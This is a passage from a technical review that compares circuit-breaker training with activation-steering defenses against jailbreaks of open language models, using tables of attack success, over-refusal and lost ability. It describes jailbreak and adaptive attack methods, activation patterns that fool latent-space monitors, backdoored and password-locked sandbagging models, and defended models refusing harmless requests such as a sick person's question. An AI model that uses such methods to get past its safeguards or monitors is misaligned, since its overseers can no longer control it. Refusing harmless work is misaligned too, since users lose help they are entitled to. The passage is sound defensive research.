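Circuit breakers have held up better against standard text attacks. In tests by Simko and colleagues on Llama-3, they cut the attack success rate of GCG from 31% to 3%, and of a stronger variant from 53% to 14%. Easley and Farquhar gave a text-based search up to ten tries per request on Gemma 2 9B, and circuit breakers reduced its success rate from 57.1% to 22.2%.

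Some of the remaining successful attacks may be less serious than they seem. Easley and Farquhar found that when attacks that paraphrase the request, as PAIR does, succeeded, they usually disguised the request's purpose so well that the answer became less useful. This could account for part of PAIR's 23.3% success rate on Mistral with RR, although they studied a different model.

Circuit breakers have failed against text attacks designed to beat them. Soon after the circuit-breaker models were released, outside researchers broke the Llama-3 version with fluent prompts, which they found through a search guided by the model's internal activations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers, against which they reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench. The claim that the defense works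 against any attack therefore does not hold even when the weights are secret.

### Where the argument fails

The defense's weakest premise is probably that every attack leads to the same harmful states. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that many different activation patterns can accompany the same harmful behavior, including patterns that monitors classify as harmless. Training on prewritten harmful text targets the states that text produces, and an attacker can look for others. In Simko and colleagues' tests, even random capitalization and translation weakened the rerouting.

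A sample of harmful text may also fail to cover what matters. Easley and Farquhar describe a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the behavior was a fixed expression of hatred. After the model was trained with circuit breakers, automatic checks suggested that the behavior had been disrupted, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in different words.

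The last premise, that a rerouted state cannot produce harmful text, is false in general, because a rotated state can keep all its information. Easley and Farquhar showed that this can happen in real models. In their backdoored models, the activations for the same harmful answer with and without the trigger could have a cosine similarity near 0 or even −1. They had trained the models to separate the two cases, so the result does not show what RR normally does.

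In practice the later layers often cannot use rerouted states, which would explain why RR does well against attacks that rely on a fixed change to the activations. The success rate of the RepE attack, which adds a fixed direction at each layer, fell from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama-3. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for models that hide an ability until they receive a password. After RR, none of the fixed interventions it tested recovered much of the ability. But an attack optimized separately for each input can keep searching until it finds a state that the later layers can still use.

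## Safety, usefulness and cost compared

The most direct test of circuit breakers against steering is the RepE attack, in which Zou and colleagues used steering to make models comply with harmful requests. They ran each model on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, took the difference between the two activations at the last token, and found the main direction of these differences at each layer. They then added a multiple of that direction at ten middle layers while the model answered. On HarmBench, RR cut this attack's success rate to less than a tenth of its original level on both Llama-3 and Mistral.

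RR offers some protection against an attacker who can steer the model, while a steering defense offers none because the attacker can leave it out. However, Zou and colleagues did not run the hardest possible test of RR, since they used the same steering strength with and without it. RR often makes harmful activations much larger in norm, so the same steering may have changed them proportionally less, and an attacker could steer more strongly.

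Both defenses are available when the developer runs the model and users can only send text. The main comparisons for this case come from papers that introduce a new steering method.

### Head-to-head tests

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with circuit breakers, CAST and a plain refusal vector. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the model refused. Their usefulness score averages the results of four tests, which cover harmless questions that sound harmful, general instructions, school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths. Each cell below gives the share of jailbreaks refused, then the usefulness score, and higher is better for both.

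| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 67.1 | 20.6% / 77.6 | 24.7% / 63.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 84.4% / 43.6 | 86.6% / 33.9 | 70.1% / 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% / 67.3 | 97.3% / 75.9 | 98.2% / 62.4 |
| CAST | 80.6% / 30.2 | 67.3% / 30.1 | 73.0% / 25.3 |
| Plain refusal vector | 100% / 29.1 | 100% / 19.7 | 99.4% / 2.4 |

AlphaSteer was safer and more useful than circuit breakers on all three models. But steering in general was not, since circuit breakers were more useful than CAST and the plain steering vector on every model, and safer than CAST on two.

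Two details may have favored AlphaSteer. The judge had to label every answer either a refusal or a jailbreak, with no category for the garbled text that circuit breakers often produce. In addition, half of AlphaSteer's 2,000 harmful training prompts came from a collection of jailbreaks, whereas the original RR recipe uses none, though Sheng and colleagues did keep the seven test attacks out of AlphaSteer's training data.

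*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared circuit breakers with another new method, BarrierSteer. BarrierSteer trains small neural networks to separate the activations of safe answers from those of unsafe ones, forming a curved boundary in activation space. When an activation falls on the unsafe side during generation, the method makes the smallest change that moves it back towards the boundary at a chosen rate.

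The tests used nine standard attacks and an adaptive attack that optimizes against the defended model. Each cell gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the nine standard attacks, then the ASR for the adaptive one. A lower ASR means the model is safer.

| Model | No defense | Vector addition | Circuit breakers | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70% | 19.0% / 62% | 9.9% / 56% | 0.0% / 53% |
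| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74% | 51.3% / 78% | 30.2% / 66% | 0.8% / 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% / 72% | 6.5% / 70% | 6.7% / 68% | 1.3% / 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62% | 19.1% / 58% | 23.9% / 49% | 0.7% / 25% |

Against the nine standard attacks, circuit breakers clearly beat plain vector addition on Gemma and Ministral but made almost no difference on Llama-2 and Qwen. They lowered the adaptive attack's success rate by only 4 to 14 points.

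BarrierSteer's near-zero scores on the nine standard attacks are less impressive because its training data included the same attack types, although the harmful requests in the test were new. The adaptive attack, which Tran and colleagues kept out of training, is a better test. BarrierSteer did much better than circuit breakers against it on three models. On Gemma, BarrierSteer's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 23 points) that its three-point lead is little evidence that it works better there.

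The steering strength used for this result is also unclear. Tran and colleagues state that they used 0.01, but the figures for every model except Qwen match those they list elsewhere for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defense, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

The two papers also report different results for plain vector addition, which stopped almost every attack in Sheng and colleagues' tests and almost none in Tran and colleagues'. Sheng and colleagues computed their vector from prompts that the model had refused or obeyed, and steered several layers. Tran and colleagues computed theirs from safe and unsafe answers, and added it at one layer with a fixed strength. If the simplest method's results can vary this much with its setup, those of a more complicated method like RR may vary too.

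### Does RR damage the model?

Reports differ on how much ability models lose through RR, from almost nothing to most of their skill at maths. The table shows GSM8K scores before and after circuit-breaker training.

| Tested by | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 78.6% | 78.5% |
| Tran and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| Tran and colleagues | Ministral-8B | 64.2% | 64.9% |
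| Sheng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 73% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 48% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 17% |

Sheng and colleagues used only 100 questions, so the six-point drop on Gemma could be partly due to chance, but the drops of 33 and 79 points are too large to be explained that way.

Tran et al. and Sheng et al. each trained their own circuit-breaker models as baselines for steering methods they hoped would do better. Tran et al. applied the rerouting loss only at layer 20, whereas the original recipe uses layers 10 and 20, and they halved the batch size. These changes may have made their version gentler and less protective. Sheng et al. give no training settings in their description of the baseline, so readers can't tell whether they tuned it for each model.

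Tuning probably matters a good deal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which its four models needed 500 training steps, whereas Zou and colleagues had used 150. It also used different learning rates for different model families. Results can vary between runs even with the same settings. In Tran and colleagues' tests on Gemma, circuit breakers lowered the average MT-Bench conversation score from 7.2 to 5.9, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points between runs. The same models did almost as well as the original on GSM8K, a maths test, so the damage would not have been visible from that test alone.

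Assogba and colleagues report even worse damage, with fluency falling almost to zero in three of their four models after circuit-breaker training. However, they rated fluency on answers to harmful prompts, where RR is meant to make the text incoherent. Because fluency made up a third of their usefulness score, this intended effect lowered the score.

The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that RR does little harm to the models its inventors tuned it for, but can seriously harm a new model when someone applies it without similar care. That is still a problem for a developer, who will usually have a new model.

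Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer's effect on ability as small, yet Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K score fell from 24.9% to 13.0% under it. The drop could come from a difference in how the researchers ran the steered models rather than from the steering itself, because the model also scored between 12% and 13.2% under three other steering methods, and its score under BarrierSteer was the same at a tenth of the strength.

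A neutral test could start from the RR models that Zou and colleagues, who invented the method, tuned and released, and fit the steering methods to the same base models. The testers would adjust each defense until every defended model refused the same share of harmless prompts, then attack each one with methods designed against its defense. They would also need to count garbled answers separately from refusals and measure the models' ability on long answers to harmless prompts.

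### Refusing harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. RR raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. Even with RR, both models refused far less often than Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, which refused 20.6% of the requests.

The outside researchers who broke the Llama-3 version with fluent prompts got a much worse result. They found that RR raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

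When a forum commenter asked why WildChat and OR-Bench disagreed, one of the researchers ran the same models on both. The RR model refused 9% of 200 WildChat requests, and Claude 3 Opus refused 20%. On OR-Bench, the RR model refused 38.5% and Opus refused 9%. The researcher read the WildChat requests that models had refused and found that most had little to do with safety. Claude, for example, would not write stories about copyrighted characters. WildChat shows how often ordinary users would be refused, but OR-Bench is the better test of whether a defense can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

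Another commenter doubted that these refusals were a flaw, since a person who asks how to install Python without doing anything illegal does sound suspicious. But the RR model also refused to help someone who said they had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment without breaking the law, and most people would call that refusal a failure.

Part of RR's improvement in robustness may come from the greater caution that causes over-refusal and not from a better defense, since a model that refuses more of everything also refuses more jailbreaks. Caution triggered by alarming words cannot fully explain the improvement, because the model also refused harmful requests in French and a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever".

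In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) offer some evidence that when circuit breakers block more attacks, they also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. They tested circuit breakers against an attack that puts a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking how people used to make a weapon. On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit-breaker training cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 0%, but refusals of harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench rose from 28.9% to 84.8%. On three other models, refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed, and the attack's success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

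Over-refusal under steering depends mostly on the steering method and its strength. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1, the model answered 91.2% of the safe questions in XSTest with AlphaSteer, 84.8% with circuit breakers and 92.4% with no defense. If anything, XSTest should favor circuit breakers, because their original training recipe includes it in the retain set.

### Training, running and adjusting the defenses

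Both approaches are quick to set up on models of this size. RR training takes about 20 minutes, and Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer to Llama-3.1 in 90 seconds. They differ more in the data they need. RR needs a varied collection of harmful answers that a developer has to write or generate. CC-Delta, a steering method from Assogba and colleagues, needs only prompts. It compares a model's activations on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and steers against the difference.

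RR adds nothing to the cost of running the model, while steering adds a little for every token:

- Adding one fixed vector took 0.07 to 0.08 milliseconds per token in Assogba and colleagues' measurements.
- AlphaSteer's matrix multiplication costs more, because on Llama-3.1 the matrix at each steered layer is as large as some of the model's own. Sheng and colleagues still consider the cost negligible next to the rest of the computation.
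- BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it changed. On one set of harmful requests, it lengthened the total generation time on Qwen2-1.5B from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds, or by about 12%.

A 12% increase could matter to a company with millions of users, but a single vector addition would not. For most developers, the bigger drawback of steering is probably that their serving software has to allow changes to activations.

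In return, the operator can adjust the defense after deployment. BarrierSteer can also combine separately trained boundaries. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm. On Qwen2-1.5B, a single boundary reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. A developer could add a category without retraining the other boundaries, whereas adding one to RR means training the model again.

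Adjusting the strength still means trading safety against usefulness. When Tran and colleagues raised BarrierSteer's strength on Qwen2-1.5B from 0.01 to 0.1, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 25% to 13%, but refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 29% to 60%. The right setting can also be hard to find. Against one attack that flips the characters in a prompt, AlphaSteer stopped 2% of attempts at a strength of 0.4 and 99% at 0.5. An operator who lowered the strength slightly to reduce refusals could lose this protection without noticing.

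The same control makes steering easy to switch off. When a company hosts the model, only the company can do this, so the risk comes from staff or from an intruder who gains access to the servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can switch steering off, whereas RR stays in the weights. But the original Llama-3, without RR, is also public, so RR helps an open release most when the developer never publishes the undefended weights.

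### Combining training and steering

Some methods combine training with steering. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland et al., 2024) introduced KL-then-steer, which trains the model on harmless prompts so that its next-token probabilities under steering match those of the original, unsteered model. The training reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The operator can then steer every prompt with less damage to ordinary answers, but still has to apply the steering at run time and can still turn it off.

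RepBend builds steering's vector differences into a training loss, so nothing extra has to run after training. The same is true of ASGUARD, which Park and colleagues propose. They first identify the attention heads (the parallel units of the attention step) that contribute to past-tense jailbreaks. They then learn multipliers that rescale those heads' output so that the model refuses, and fine-tune the model on refusals with the multipliers in place. Finally, they remove the multipliers, and the safer behavior remains in the weights.

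Park and colleagues compared both methods with circuit breakers. Each cell gives the success rate of the past-tense attack, then the share of harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ASGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% / 28.9% | 0% / 84.8% | 11% / 77.9% | 8% / 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% / 12.9% | 47% / 13.1% | 30% / 12.2% | 8% / 70.5% |
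| Gemma-2-9B | 38% / 70.5% | 36% / 71.1% | 27% / 84.7% | 19% / 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% / 43.5% | 20% / 43.1% | 23% / 42.8% | 9% / 69.2% |

ASGUARD was built for this particular attack and, as expected, had the lowest attack success rate on every model except Llama-3.1. It also made all four models refuse many more harmless prompts. Only RepBend on Qwen greatly reduced successful attacks without increasing over-refusal, and the attack still worked 30% of the time.
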